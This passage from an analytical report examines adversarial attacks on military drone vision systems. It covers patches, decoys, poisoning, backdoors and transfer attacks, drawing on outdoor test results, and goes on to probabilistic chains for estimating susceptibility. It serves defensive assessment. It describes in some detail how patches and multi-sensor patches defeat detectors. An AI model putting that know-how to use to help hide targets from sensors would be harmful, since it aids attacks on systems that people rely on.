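A simplified model shows why a small ε can be enough. Suppose the model multiplies each value in the image by a weight, adds up the results and answers "vehicle" if the sum is positive. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. Suppose also that every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and that the attacker changes each value by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the attacker moves every value in the direction that lowers the sum, the sum falls by 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.03, or 0.92. Random noise of the same strength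 typically shifts it by only about 0.017, because the increases and decreases mostly cancel. The attacker's change shifts the sum about 55 times as far as the noise does, and this ratio grows with the square root of the number of values.

Real networks are more complicated, but many respond to small changes similarly enough for the search to succeed. A model that works despite ordinary camera noise may therefore still fail when the input contains a designed change of the same strength.

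The definition suits an attacker who can edit every pixel. Troops on a road can only alter physical objects, and they don't control the distance or angle from which the camera photographs those objects. They are more likely to use an adversarial patch, which confines the change to one area, such as a printed sheet, but allows any colours within it. The change is larger than ε, and a person looking at the image would usually notice it.

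### Missed objects and false objects

An attack can make a model miss a real object (a false negative) or report one that isn't there (a false positive). The example drone could fail to report a column of vehicles or could report vehicles on an empty road, and either error can result in a mission kill.

Protecting a detector against attacks that hide vehicles can make it more vulnerable to attacks that make it report vehicles that aren't there. A detector gives each candidate object a confidence score and reports those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold recovers some vehicles whose scores an attack has reduced, but the detector also reports more rocks, shadows and deliberate fakes as vehicles. An engineer who sets the threshold after testing only hiding attacks may make it easier for an attacker to cause false detections.

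A decoy, such as an inflatable tank, causes a false positive by resembling the real thing. Its maker doesn't need to know anything about the model, and it may deceive a human observer too. A patch instead depends on how a particular model, or a similar one, weighs the pixels, and a person can usually still recognise the vehicle underneath.

### Poisoning and backdoors

In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data so that training builds an error into the model's weights. Poisoning can create a backdoor, a learned association between a trigger, such as a particular mark, and a wrong answer. A model with a backdoor performs normally until the trigger appears in its input.

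The National Academies chapter calls backdoors particularly insidious because an attacker can plant one without changing the training labels. Checking that every picture of a truck is labelled "truck" would not reveal it. The chapter also describes testing for every possible trigger as intractable. Even a pattern of 25 squares, each black or white, has about 34 million versions, not counting changes in size, position or colour.

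A backdoor, like dormant code in Bryant's scheme, counts as a hit only when its trigger causes a wrong output during a mission. The contribution of backdoors to P_H therefore depends on whether the model contains one and whether the trigger appears in the model's input.

Retraining on battlefield images gives an enemy more chances to corrupt the training data, because the enemy controls part of what those images show. The National Academies chapter treats this as an inherent trade-off, since fresh data keeps a model current but may contain material that the enemy wants it to learn. *Advancing the Research and Development of Assured Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Shipp, Clouse and colleagues, 2020), a paper from a US defence working group, describes a gradual version called a "boiling frog" attack, which targets software that learns what is normal from live data. The attacker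 makes the data stranger in steps too small to raise an alert.

The success rate of poisoning in practice is much less certain. Shipp and colleagues cite a benchmark study in which simple changes to the training procedure made previously successful poisoned examples ineffective. The study also found that some classes of object were easier to attack than others. A single successful demonstration therefore doesn't establish how likely poisoning is to work, and the working group said the real-world risk still had to be quantified.

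### How much the attacker has to know

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model completely and can calculate its gradient. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the model, so they train a substitute, design an input that fools the substitute, and hope that the real model makes the same mistake. This carry-over is called transfer.

In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (RAND Corporation, 2022), Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues tested cases between the two extremes. They trained a simple network on CIFAR-10, a public collection of about 60,000 tiny images in ten classes. The network classified 73 per cent of clean images correctly. They then attacked it using five levels of attacker knowledge.

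| What the attacker has | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| The complete model, including its weights (white-box) | 8% |
| The training data and the network's design | 10% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| The network's design only | 15% |
| None of these (black-box) | 18% |

The white-box attack made the network less accurate than random guessing, which would score 10 per cent with ten equally common classes. The black-box attack lowered accuracy by 55 percentage points, compared with 65 for the white-box attack. Blurring the images used to train the attacker's substitute network, to imitate a different camera, raised accuracy under attack only from 18 to 20 per cent.

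These figures probably overstate how well attacks transfer between military systems. The attacker's substitute model was trained on images very similar to the target's, and the researchers suggest that this similarity may explain the strong black-box result. They also let the attacker alter every pixel digitally, so printing, distance and weather could not weaken the attack. They recommended that the US Department of Defense repeat the measurement on models it uses.

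The result still limits how far an engineer can rely on keeping a model secret. The National Academies committee found that attacks requiring unimpeded access to a model are unlikely to be practical against air force systems with ordinary protections. It added that such attacks may still succeed if the enemy designs them on a more accessible model and then transfers them to the target. A drone maker who starts from an open-source vision model, as Ukrainian developers often do, gives the enemy a good substitute to design attacks on.

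### A Jeep under a drone

In their outdoor experiment, Zhang and colleagues drove a Jeep around a remote desert property with buildings and dense foliage while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). They fixed printed patches to the Jeep and laid others on the ground along its route. They then ran three vehicle detectors, each trained on a different set of images, on the video. They had designed the patches with full knowledge of the detectors, which is the best case for an attacker.

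On digital images, the patches almost eliminated detection by all three models. Outdoors, they sometimes made a detector mark the Jeep as two objects, but this stopped above about 100 feet (30 metres), where the camera could no longer resolve the pattern clearly. The study gives no outdoor success rate that an analyst could use in an estimate. The comparison is also hard to interpret because two of the detectors had not been trained on desert scenes, and one of them often labelled the Jeep a building even without a patch.

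The researchers concluded that a patch would have to be at least the size of a football field, too large for a moving vehicle, to work in their operational scenario, where a surveillance aircraft was some 250 kilometres away. That figure doesn't apply to a small drone, which flies much closer to its target.

They also argued that a nearly perfect patch would fail against video. If it hid the vehicle in 99 per cent of frames, a camera recording 30 frames a second would still detect the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds, often enough to follow it. This calculation assumes that errors in different frames are independent, as they acknowledged in a note. But consecutive frames share the same light, angle and patch, so errors are likely to come in long runs. If the outcome could change only once every ten seconds, with the same 99 per cent success rate, the average wait for a detection would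 be about 17 minutes, and the drone might have left by then.

### Outdoor tests at 40 and 60 metres

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, ran a more systematic comparison, again using a white-box attack. They trained a detector on overhead images of cars and designed two main kinds of patch, one covering much of the roof and the other made of strips on the ground around the car. They collected more than 7,000 frames by filming three of their own cars from about 40 metres, the height of a ten-storey building, and from a drone at about 60 metres.

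The main measure is the detector's confidence that an object is present. In the results below, a value of 0.25 means that the patch reduced average confidence to a quarter of its level without a patch.

| Patch and height | Best digital result | Outdoor results |
|---|---|---|
| On the roof, 40 m | 0.27 | 0.20 to 0.34 |
| Around the car, 40 m | 0.14 | 0.43 and 0.75 |
| On the roof, 60 m | Not tested | 0.21, 0.51 and 0.75 |

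The digital and outdoor averages come from slightly different formulas, so they are only roughly comparable, but the gap between them depended heavily on the patch. The roof patch worked almost as well outdoors at 40 metres as it did digitally. The strips were the best digital attack but did much worse in the street, so digital tests alone would have ranked the threats in the wrong order.

The abstract gives 0.197 to 0.343 as the physical result for the roof patch, but that range covers only the street filmed from a height of 40 metres. Two of the three results from 60 metres are considerably weaker. The sites also differed, so the extra height may not be the cause.

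These ratios compare average confidence scores and are not probabilities of missing the car. Suppose a detector normally gives a car a confidence of 0.9 and reports anything above 0.5. A ratio of 0.25 would lower the average to about 0.23, and the detector would usually miss the car. A ratio of 0.75 would lower it to about 0.68, and the detector would usually still report the car. The averages also don't show how long each gap in detection lasts, which an analyst needs to know to decide whether the error exceeded the tolerance.

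Woo and Lee also tested random patterns, which did more damage than their conclusions suggest. They scored digital detection by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more objects, locates them more accurately and makes fewer false reports. The detector scored 56 without a patch, 6 with a designed roof patch and 20 with a random pattern in the same place. The random pattern therefore produced over 70 per cent of the drop caused by the designed patch. The design made more difference to the detector's confidence, which fell by 29 per cent with the random pattern and 73 per cent with the designed one. The outdoor ratios compare a patched car with a bare one, so they do not show how much of the effect came from simply covering the roof.

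### Distance, angle, weather and resolution

A patch can work only if enough of its detail reaches the model. For a camera pointing straight down, the number of pixels across a patch is

n = w × N / (2h × tan(θ/2))

where w is the patch's width, N the number of pixels across the image, h the height and θ the camera's angle of view. Take a generic camera with 1,920 pixels across and a 60-degree view, and a patch 1.2 metres wide, about the size of the roof patch above. It covers some 50 pixels from 40 metres, 17 from 120 metres and 5 from 400 metres. At 5 pixels, most of the pattern has blurred into an average colour, but a car four metres long still covers about 17 and may remain detectable.

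A longer lens narrows θ and restores the detail, which makes both the detector and the patch more effective. Shrinking the image during preprocessing has the opposite effect. The height limit of about 30 metres in the desert flights therefore applies only to that combination of patch, camera and detector. An engineer applying a result to another platform should compare the number of pixels across the patch rather than the height in metres.

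The viewing angle matters because a patch lying flat looks shorter when seen from a lower angle. From 30 degrees above the horizon, it appears half as long as it does from directly overhead, and from 10 degrees, about a sixth as long. Enemy troops can choose where to put a patch, but they usually can't control the position from which the drone views it.

In the 60-metre test, the roof patch reduced confidence to 0.21 of normal in shade but only to 0.51 and 0.75 in sunshine, perhaps because strong light washes out printed colours. The 40-metre results varied much less, so three measurements from one car park aren't enough to establish how light affects the patch. Motion had less effect than light, with a ratio of 0.34 or 0.29 for a moving car and 0.20 to 0.29 for a stationary one.

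Bad weather weakens both the detector and the attack. When Woo and Lee added simulated rain, fog, snow and lighting changes to their digital images, the detector's score without any patch fell from 56 to 34. The same changes made the designed roof patch slightly less effective, so that it reduced confidence by 64 per cent instead of 73. The detector would therefore have missed some of the patched vehicles on a foggy day even without the patch. To measure the patch's effect, testers need to compare patched and unpatched vehicles in the same weather.

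### Infrared and radar

A thermal camera records heat, so a pattern of printed colours may not work against it. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) explains that hot or cold materials cannot directly reproduce the colour textures used in visible-light attacks. *AdvDyn* (2026) adds that heat spreads across a surface, blurring the sharp edges a pattern needs, and that temperatures drift as conditions change. To address this, it proposes a surface that electronically changes how strongly it radiates heat. Because conditions vary, a thermal test on a single afternoon covers few of the conditions an attacker or defender would face.

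Attacks that use a fixed shape can still work in the physical world. *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection* (2026) reports an attack in which the outline of a heat-blocking material hides a person from an infrared detector. In physical tests, it succeeded more than 88 per cent of the time at distances beyond 25 metres, with the detector's confidence threshold set at 0.5. The figure is for people rather than vehicles, and the detector might have found some of them at a lower threshold. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that attacks generally fail outside digital images.

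The RAND study's best evidence on radar comes from a simulation. Synthetic aperture radar builds a detailed image from echoes that a moving sensor collects along its path. Zhang and colleagues trained a detector to find and identify ten types of military vehicle in such images, then digitally added the bright spot that a small metal reflector would cause. The detector's mean average precision (mAP), a measure of detection accuracy, fell from 57 to 32 when the spot was on the vehicle and stayed at 57 when it was placed randomly elsewhere. After the detector was retrained on images with reflectors, its mAP recovered to 56.

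The researchers judged reflectors a poor way to hide things because the bright spot draws attention to the place. That argument is convincing for a human analyst who can send another sensor to look. For a platform acting alone, the fall to 32 is the relevant figure until someone notices the trick and retrains the model. The researchers did not test larger reflectors or the effect of radar resolution, and the academic attacks on radar recognition they found were all digital.

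### Attacks on several sensors at once

Zhang and colleagues argued that an adversarial attack was limited to one type of sensor, so a platform that combined several types would probably defeat it. For example, a printed patch would not fool a radar. They based this argument on earlier literature and an expert interview, and did not attack a combined system.

For cameras, later work has made part of the claim out of date. *CDUPatch* (2025) describes a single patch designed against both visible-light and infrared vehicle detectors. The method relies on the fact that differently coloured areas also look different to a thermal camera, and it uses software trained to predict the thermal pattern from the printed one. In outdoor black-box tests with the camera 10 to 80 metres from the vehicles, the patch worked in both kinds of image, even after large changes of angle. Its effect was still limited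 by distance, viewing angle, patch size and the vehicle's orientation.

Adding a thermal camera to an ordinary one therefore protects less than it seems to, because one object can mislead both. This would be a common-cause failure, in which one event defeats several protections that the designer assumed were independent. The argument about radar may still hold, since the *CDUPatch* tests didn't include radar. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) tells prospective contractors that the red team must consider effects on multiple sensors, which suggests that the agency considers the question open.

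Sensors can also fail together without an attack. Zhang and colleagues examined the Uber test car, equipped with a camera, radar and lidar, that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. By their account, two of the three sensor systems failed to detect her correctly as she walked her bicycle across the road, so a majority vote would also have failed. The car's software changed its label for her at least six times in the last 5.6 seconds and discarded its record of her previous movements each time. An attack that made the label keep changing could have misled that software in a similar way, even if most individual frames were labelled correctly.

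### The dispute over how serious the threat is

Zhang and colleagues concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to US defence applications than academic research implies. They argued that these attacks require too much knowledge and are too hard to deploy, and that an enemy often has cheaper and more effective conventional methods. They also failed to reproduce some published attacks and suspected that the original examples were cherry-picked.

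In their own benchmark, the attacker with no information did almost as well as the one with full information, which weakens the point about the attacker's knowledge. The point about deployment rests on the desert flights and the distances in their scenario, and it is persuasive for an aircraft observing from 250 kilometres away.

The researchers measured the advantage of conventional methods only for sound. Software that identified speakers of Mandarin Chinese was right 82 per cent of the time on unaltered recordings. Its accuracy fell to 70 per cent under a sophisticated adversarial attack, 56 per cent with added static and 32 per cent with a lower sampling rate. The comparison somewhat favoured the conventional methods, because the adversarial attack was designed to fool transcription software, not speaker identification. For radar, the researchers reasoned that an enemy able to transmit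 false echoes could deceive people as well as software, and so would gain little by targeting the software alone. For cameras, they made no comparison with nets or paint. Woo and Lee's digital tests give the researchers' argument some support, because a random roof pattern, made with no knowledge of the model, caused much of the loss in performance.

Physical attacks on image recognition can be inexpensive. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025) misled traffic-sign recognition with equipment that cost less than 50 US dollars and took a few tens of seconds to deploy. They also built a detector that caught the attack very reliably. However, a traffic sign near a road is a much easier target than a vehicle below a drone, so the low cost doesn't show that an aerial attack would be easy.

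More fundamentally, the cost argument is of limited use for estimating P_H because it helps predict which method the enemy will choose, not how often the component will fail. If the enemy uses a camouflage net instead of a patch and the drone fails to detect the column, that still counts as a hit, so the cheaper method only moves probability from one line of the exposure list to another.

RAND's conclusion also doesn't cover decoys. The researchers left them out for lack of time and resources and because of their sponsor's preference, although they noted that floods of false detections could overwhelm the people who review them. CSIS's interviews in Ukraine, however, suggest that recognition software correctly identifies some decoys that deceive people. Neither source gives a rate of false positives under attack.

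DARPA is more agnostic. It says on its *SABER* page that researchers typically test these attacks under much more controlled conditions than those on a battlefield, and that the operational risks "remain largely unknown". The outdoor studies fit that description. Woo and Lee attacked a detector they knew completely, using their own cars, and measured its confidence rather than mission success.

Bastian says that most earlier academic work ignores both physically realisable attacks and the full system around the model. The point about physical attacks looks dated for aerial cameras. Eight of the fourteen attacks on optical sensors listed by Chen and Chu are physical, and at least four of those eight include a black-box test. The point about the full system holds up better, since one can learn little from a detector's score about the tracking, cross-checks and decisions that follow it. Bastian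 also told DARPA that nobody had fully explored how an enemy could combine different kinds of attack.

The agency plans to vary how much its red team knows about each system, which would extend RAND's knowledge experiment to real platforms. This work will probably take some time. In May 2026, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year SABER contract that includes field tests. Until such tests produce figures, it is fair to call P_H unknown, but that gives an engineer no reason to set it to zero or one.

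Alhajjar (2022), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, an article for the NATO-affiliated Joint Air Power Competence Centre, calls the threat "tangible" and argues that defence almost certainly cannot count on such attacks being rare. His examples include a school bus that a model took for an ostrich and pieces of tape that misled a self-driving car. None of his examples comes from a military operation, so they show that the weakness exists but not how common such attacks are in defence. His better argument is that the enemy will have the opportunity to attack, because armies want to send autonomous systems into the areas most dangerous for soldiers, which are often where the enemy has the most control over the surroundings.

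That argument applies directly to the example drone, which has one camera, flies over a road that the enemy occupies, and has no operator watching when its link is down. RAND's scenario had three types of sensor, a distant aircraft and people reviewing the detections, although those people would have seen only what the software had already found. The outdoor tests at 10 to 80 metres are closer to the drone's situation if it flies low, and they show that hiding a vehicle from a camera is possible. But an enemy without the drone's model would have to rely on transfer and guess the drone's height, its viewing angle and the light in advance.

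## Estimating susceptibility as a probability

To make the example drone overlook a column of vehicles, an enemy must have a pattern that works on the drone's network, know where the drone will be, and get the pattern in front of the camera clearly enough to have an effect. If any of these steps fails, no hit occurs. An analyst can therefore estimate P_H by assigning a probability to each step and multiplying them, as survivability engineers already do for missiles.

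### The chain for an AI component

Bryant divides a missile attack into five steps: a weapon is active and searching, detects the aircraft, launches, reaches an intercept, and hits. With the initials of those steps,

P_H = P_A × P_D|A × P_L|D × P_I|L × P_H|I

Each factor after the first is the probability that a step succeeds, given that all the earlier steps have. P_L|D, for example, is the probability that the enemy launches, given that they have detected the aircraft. Bryant uses the same formula for cyber weapons but changes the steps, so that "launch" means sending code along a chosen path into the aircraft and "intercept" means implanting it. The steps need to change again for an AI component, because the enemy may attack it without ever touching its code.

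| Step | Missile | Attack on an AI component | Example drone (illustrative) | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Weapon is active and searching | Enemy has a usable attack and is active | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| D | Weapon detects the aircraft | Enemy finds the platform or predicts its route | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| L | Weapon launches | Enemy delivers the false input | 0.8 | 0.24 |
| I | Missile reaches an intercept | Input survives the sensor and filters | 0.5 | 0.12 |
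| H | Missile hits | Output errs beyond the tolerance | 0.5 | 0.06 |

The drone's P_H is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.06, or about one mission in seventeen, even though each step has at least an even chance of success. For simplicity, the example assumes that the drone faces only one kind of attack, a changed scene on the road. The "filters" in the fourth step are those inside the component's boundary, such as noise removal. The inertial cross-check is part of P_K|H instead.

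Other attacks need small changes to the chain. For a jammer that runs continuously, P_D|A is 1, and P_H would be 0.10 if the drone's other numbers stayed the same. For a backdoor, the steps come in a different order, so the analyst has to rewrite the chain, starting with the probability that the model contains a backdoor.

### Where the numbers come from

No single source covers all five steps.

| Step | Main source | Main weakness of that source |
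|---|---|---|
| Usable attack, active enemy | Intelligence reports and records of past attacks | They cover only attacks that somebody noticed |
| Finds the platform or predicts its route | Signature models, which calculate how far away an enemy can detect the platform's radio, heat or shape, and a study of likely routes | The enemy may use a kind of sensor that the model leaves out |
| Delivers the false input | Range trials and exercises with a red team | The red team may be better or worse at it than the enemy |
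| Input survives the sensor and filters | Range trials and bench tests with the real camera | A few days of trials cover few kinds of light and weather |
| Output errs beyond the tolerance | Tests of the model | Testers often count wrong images, not errors that outlast the tolerance |

Trials and intelligence often depend on each other. DOT&E's *Joint Aircraft Survivability Program (JASP)*, a report by the Pentagon's test office on work in 2022, describes a 15-month effort to collect flight-test data and use them to check simulations of radio countermeasures. Where no validated simulator of an enemy system existed, the programme worked with the intelligence community to build a test environment around a model of the threat. If that model is wrong, such a trial can give the wrong probability even when it measures the countermeasure well.

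DOT&E reports that six of the acquisition programmes it oversees used the program's model of surface-to-air missile engagements, while only one used the program's cyber model. The toolset DOT&E lists includes no model of attacks on learned software.

Expert judgement should be the last resort. Bryant (2025), in *Predicting Cyber Attack Probability using Probabilistic Attack Trees*, recommends starting with historical and design data, then using simple statistical models, and asking experts for a number directly only when neither is available. As an example of historical data, he uses a US defence study of insider risk, which found 83 confirmed cases of insiders taking information out between 1985 and 2017, in a workforce of two to three million. This is about one in a million per person per year. Bryant raises the rate to one in 100,000 by assuming that nine out of ten insiders are never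 caught, then multiplies by 200 operators to get a probability of 0.002.

The calculation produces an estimate from a small amount of public data, but that estimate can't be used directly as P_H, which is a probability per mission. The figure of one in a million only works as a yearly rate, because 83 people among 2.6 million is about one in 31,000 over the whole period. Dividing the yearly rate by the number of missions would also be wrong, because an insider who leaks the drone's model once may help the enemy on every later mission.

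### Why a laboratory success rate is not P_H

Research papers on adversarial inputs commonly report an attack success rate, the share of altered inputs that make the model err. This rate estimates only P_H|I in the chain, because the researchers feed the altered inputs straight into the model, which amounts to setting the four earlier factors to 1.

Suppose a laboratory reports 90 per cent success against the drone's network. Replacing the last factor with 0.9 gives a susceptibility of 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.108, so an engineer who used 0.9 as the susceptibility would overestimate it by a factor of about eight.

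Outdoor tests cover more of the chain. Woo and Lee filmed a patched car with a real camera, so their result already included the effects of the lens and the air on the pattern. A success rate from such a test would estimate the last two factors together, and multiplying it by P_I|L would count the camera's effect twice.

The attacker's knowledge needs the same care, because it can affect either the first or the last step. If "usable attack" in the first step means an attack built with a stolen copy of the model, the last step calls for a white-box success rate. If it means any attack, the last step calls for an average of the white-box and black-box rates, weighted by the probability that the enemy has a copy. For example, if an active enemy has a copy with probability 0.25, and the attack works 80 per cent of the time with a copy and 40 per cent without, the last factor is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75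 × 0.4 = 0.5, which is one way to arrive at the drone's figure. RAND found a fairly small gap between the two cases in its digital tests, but the gap may well be larger for military models. Lowering the first factor because the enemy probably has no copy, and then using a black-box success rate, would discount the attack twice for the same lack of knowledge.

### Expert ranges and Monte Carlo simulation

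Bryant gives a worked example for a cyber attack on an aircraft. Cyber experts scored each step with a range that they thought had a 90 per cent chance of containing the true value. They then rescored the same attack for an aircraft with an intrusion detection system on its main data bus, the shared wiring through which the avionics exchange messages.

| Step | Experts' 90% range | Mean | Mean with intrusion detection |
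|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker is active and searching | 72.8–85.4% | 79.1% | 79.1% |
| Detects the aircraft in cyberspace | 58.0–70.8% | 64.4% | 64.4% |
| Finds a path and launches | 58.1–71.7% | 64.9% | 64.9% |
| Implants the code | 59.7–73.0% | 66.3% | 30.0% |
| Triggers the code | 75.9–88.0% | 81.9% | 81.9% |
| Malfunction kills the aircraft or mission | 86.8–93.2% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| **Result: P_K** | **12.72–19.57%** | **16.15%** | **7.30%** |

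The first five steps make up P_H, which is about 18 per cent without the detection system. The sixth is P_K|H.

Analysts can't simply multiply the ranges, so they usually use Monte Carlo simulation. The software randomly draws one value for each step from that step's range, with values near the middle more likely. It multiplies the six values and repeats this thousands of times. The average of the products is the mean P_K, and their spread shows how uncertain that estimate is.

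The simulation adds only a range, since multiplying the six means by hand gives 16.16 per cent, practically the same answer. That range depends on whether the experts' errors are independent across the six steps. Bryant's figures match what independent draws would give, in which an overestimate of one step tends to cancel an underestimate of another. But the same people scored all six steps, so if they overrate the attacker's skill in general, all their estimates will be too high. If all six errors moved together, the 90 per cent range would run from 9.6 to 26.0 per cent, more than twice as wide as Bryant's.

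The input ranges also look too narrow. The experts placed the chance of implanting the code within a range of about 13 percentage points, although the briefing says that nobody has yet used cyber weapons against aircraft on a large scale. Untrained assessors are typically overconfident in this way. According to Bryant's 2025 article, training can bring about 85 per cent of people to the point where their 90 per cent ranges contain the truth about 90 per cent of the time. Trainers can check this only with questions whose answers they know, which rules out questions about an enemy's skill with adversarial patches, and good calibration on one subject may not carry over to another.

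The comparison between the two designs is more reliable than either P_K estimate. Because P_K is a product, the detection system's cut in one factor from 66.3 to 30 per cent lowers P_K by 55 per cent, even if the experts misjudged the other five factors. That reduction does depend on the 30 per cent estimate, which came from experts who knew the design had a new defence. Bryant calls the chain a tool for finding the best mitigations, "not a prediction", and his example supports that limited use.

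### Scoring smaller steps

In the later *Modeling Cyber Survivability*, Bryant (2024) argues that people are bad at combining the stages of an attack in their heads, so experts should judge small steps and leave the combining to software. He applies this to an imaginary combat drone, where the estimated probability is 30 to 70 per cent for an attack through the supply chain and 65 to 85 per cent for triggering the planted code by radio. The combined range is 21.9 to 53.1 per cent, with a mean of 37.4 per cent.

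These ranges are much wider than those in the earlier example and probably reflect the real uncertainty better. Nearly all the width of the result comes from the first step, so an analyst with time for one more study should examine the supply chain rather than the radio trigger.

The 2025 article goes further and replaces the chain with an attack tree, a diagram that starts from a loss and branches into the ways an attacker could cause it. Where the attacker needs several things at once, the probabilities multiply, as in a chain. Where any one of several routes is enough, and the routes are independent, the combined probability is

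P = 1 − (1 − P_1)(1 − P_2) … (1 − P_n)

Two routes with probabilities of 0.06 and 0.01 give a total of 0.069. In a single chain, halving any step halves P_H, so the formula gives no reason to fix one step before another. Here, halving the larger probability lowers the total by 43 per cent, while halving the smaller lowers it by only 7 per cent. Bryant measures this effect with elasticity, the proportional change in the total for a given proportional change in one entry. In his invented example, the ground station is the most promising place to spend money. Experts thought an attacker had a 7 per cent chance of taking it over through a classified network.

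For entries that recur across many trees, Bryant builds a small model from a survey. Cyber test experts answered 45 questions, estimating the chance of success for every combination of five attacker goals, three levels of component robustness and three levels of maturity in the design process. An earlier version with more factors needed 720 questions, which was impractical. A regression then turned the answers into a formula, which gave a probability of 0.30 for one component in the example. Bryant cites research in which such formulas outperform the experts who supplied the answers, because people give inconsistent answers to the same problem. That is plausible, but the regression can only remove errors that differ between answers. If all the experts overrate a defence, the formula will reproduce that error. A year earlier, Bryant was more doubtful, writing that algorithms and AI had shown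 no improvement over humans at producing such probabilities.

This kind of survey would suit a vision model fairly well, since the factors are easy to name: the number of pixels across the pattern, the light, the viewing angle, and the attacker's knowledge. An engineer could also test many of the combinations instead of asking about them.

Dividing an attack into smaller steps can lower the estimate by itself. Someone who would give a whole step a probability of 0.5 might give each of its three parts 0.7. The product is 0.34, about a third lower, although nothing about the enemy has changed. Leaving out a branch of a tree also lowers the total. Analysts who compare two designs should therefore divide the attack the same way for both.

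The article's result also covers less than the full P_H in the chain above. Bryant estimates the chance of success once the adversary has decided to attack by a particular method, and he leaves the likelihood of that decision to intelligence experts. For the example drone, the matching figure omits P_A and is 0.12, twice the full P_H of 0.06.

The best argument for giving small attack steps numerical probabilities is that tests can show the estimates are wrong. If experts give each of twenty steps a probability of about 30 per cent and a red team succeeds at fifteen, the estimates were too low, whereas no test result could disprove a rating of "moderate". This checking has barely begun. Bryant lists validation on real, complex systems as future research, although COLE, the modelling tool in his 2024 briefing, has passed formal reviews. The tool is still in use. DSIAC (2026) lists, on the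 agenda of a June 2026 meeting, a talk on using it to model cyber attacks on the MH-60 helicopter.

### When the steps depend on each other

Multiplying the factors is correct if each one is conditional on all the earlier steps. It goes wrong when engineers measure each step separately as an average over all missions and then multiply the averages.

Adams, Kyer and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Models for Military Kill Chains*, model a chain of six steps, from finding a target to assessing the damage. If three steps each have a 0.9 probability of success and the other three 0.8, the whole chain has a 0.373 probability of success, which 1,000 simulated chains confirmed. Their model lets each step depend only on whether the previous step succeeded, so it can't account for factors that affect several steps at once, such as the weather. They leave those to future work.

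Flying height is another such influence. A second example drone flies low on half its missions and high on the other half. On low flights the enemy has more trouble finding it, but its camera captures patterns on the ground much more clearly. The numbers below are illustrative and have the same averages as the first drone's.

| | Low flights | High flights | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy finds the drone | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
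| Input survives the sensor and filters | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Output errs beyond the tolerance | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| P_H, with the other two factors at 0.5 and 0.8 | 0.077 | 0.014 | 0.046 |

Multiplying the averages gives 0.06, but the true P_H is 0.046, because the enemy mostly finds the drone on flights where the pattern does not work. The product can also be too low. If the enemy found the drone equally often at both heights, the true P_H would be 0.082, because most inputs that survive the camera would do so on low flights, where the network is also most likely to err.

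The remedy is to calculate the chain separately for each condition and then average the results. This is also more useful because it shows that the low flights are about five times as dangerous.

Missions can also depend on each other, because an enemy who has a usable attack one day will usually still have it the next. At 0.06 per mission, the expected number of hits on the example drone over twenty missions is 1.2. If the missions were independent, the chance of at least one hit would be 71 per cent. Suppose instead that P_A describes the whole period, so that the enemy either has the attack throughout or never has it. The expected number of hits is still 1.2, but the chance of at least one falls to 46 per cent. In the half of cases where the enemy has the attack, the drone takes an average of 2.4 hits, and a commander who had planned for steady, occasional losses would be unprepared.

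### An enemy who chooses and adapts

Many people who accept this arithmetic would still reject the result because they think P_H can't be treated as a probability. Engineers can measure how fast a bearing wears out because the bearing doesn't adapt to what they learn, but an enemy picks the attack that works best and switches to another when it stops working. The formula in Adams and colleagues requires success probabilities that are known and stationary, whereas the Latvian interference counts rose rapidly and were far from stationary.

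The objection is stronger for software than for missiles. Missile crews adapt as well, but Bryant points out that a known missile can still be lethal, whereas defenders can make a known cyber weapon harmless relatively easily. Adversarial patterns seem to fall in between. RAND's radar detector recovered almost completely after the researchers retrained it on images with reflectors, but that required new training images and someone who knew what to look for. An attack might succeed on most missions in its first week and on hardly any a month later, so its average success rate would not be accurate for either period.

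The problem is worst for P_A, because it depends directly on a decision by the enemy. *Simulating Risks & Impacts of Cyberattacks on Critical Infrastructure* (Spafford, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Purdue University project that aims to develop a method for estimating how likely adversaries are to take various actions. The need to develop one suggests that engineers have no standard method to use.

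Engineers can state the enemy's choice as a condition instead of estimating it. For example, if an enemy on the road is using printed patterns, the drone's P_H is 0.12. The later steps depend mostly on optics and software, which testers can measure repeatedly. This makes the estimate defensible, but somebody still has to judge how likely the condition is before comparing the threat with a missile.

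Reporting a range is a weaker reply. If the probabilities of the example drone's steps had 90 per cent ranges of plus or minus 0.2 (0.1 for delivery), drawing them independently would put P_H between roughly 0.02 and 0.12. This sixfold range at least makes it clear that the second decimal place is unreliable. However, it covers only uncertainty about the listed steps, and an attack that nobody thought of could put the true probability far outside it.

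A worst-case estimate allows for an intelligent enemy who chooses the most effective attack. The analyst lists the attacks that the estimate permits, calculates P_H for each, and keeps the highest, so the figure is not too low whichever listed attack the enemy chooses. But if the list includes an insider who loads a sabotaged model before take-off, the worst case is close to 1 for almost any design, and the figure does not help in choosing between designs. A usable list needs limits on the attacker's access, knowledge and equipment. It also needs a date, because those limits will change.

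Bryant's own reply, the most modest, is to use the chain only for comparing designs. Errors in the shared factors then cancel, as they did with the intrusion detection system. But the comparison fails if the enemy reacts to the new design. Suppose an active enemy can either paint vehicles, with a P_H of 0.12, or set out decoys, with a P_H of 0.08. Retraining the network cuts the figure for painting to 0.03. This removes three quarters of the risk if the enemy keeps painting vehicles, but an enemy who notices the change will switch to decoys, so P_H falls only from 0.12 to 0.08, or by one third. The comparison is fair only if the analyst calculates P_H for each design against the attack that works best against it.

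## Estimating vulnerability after the component has failed

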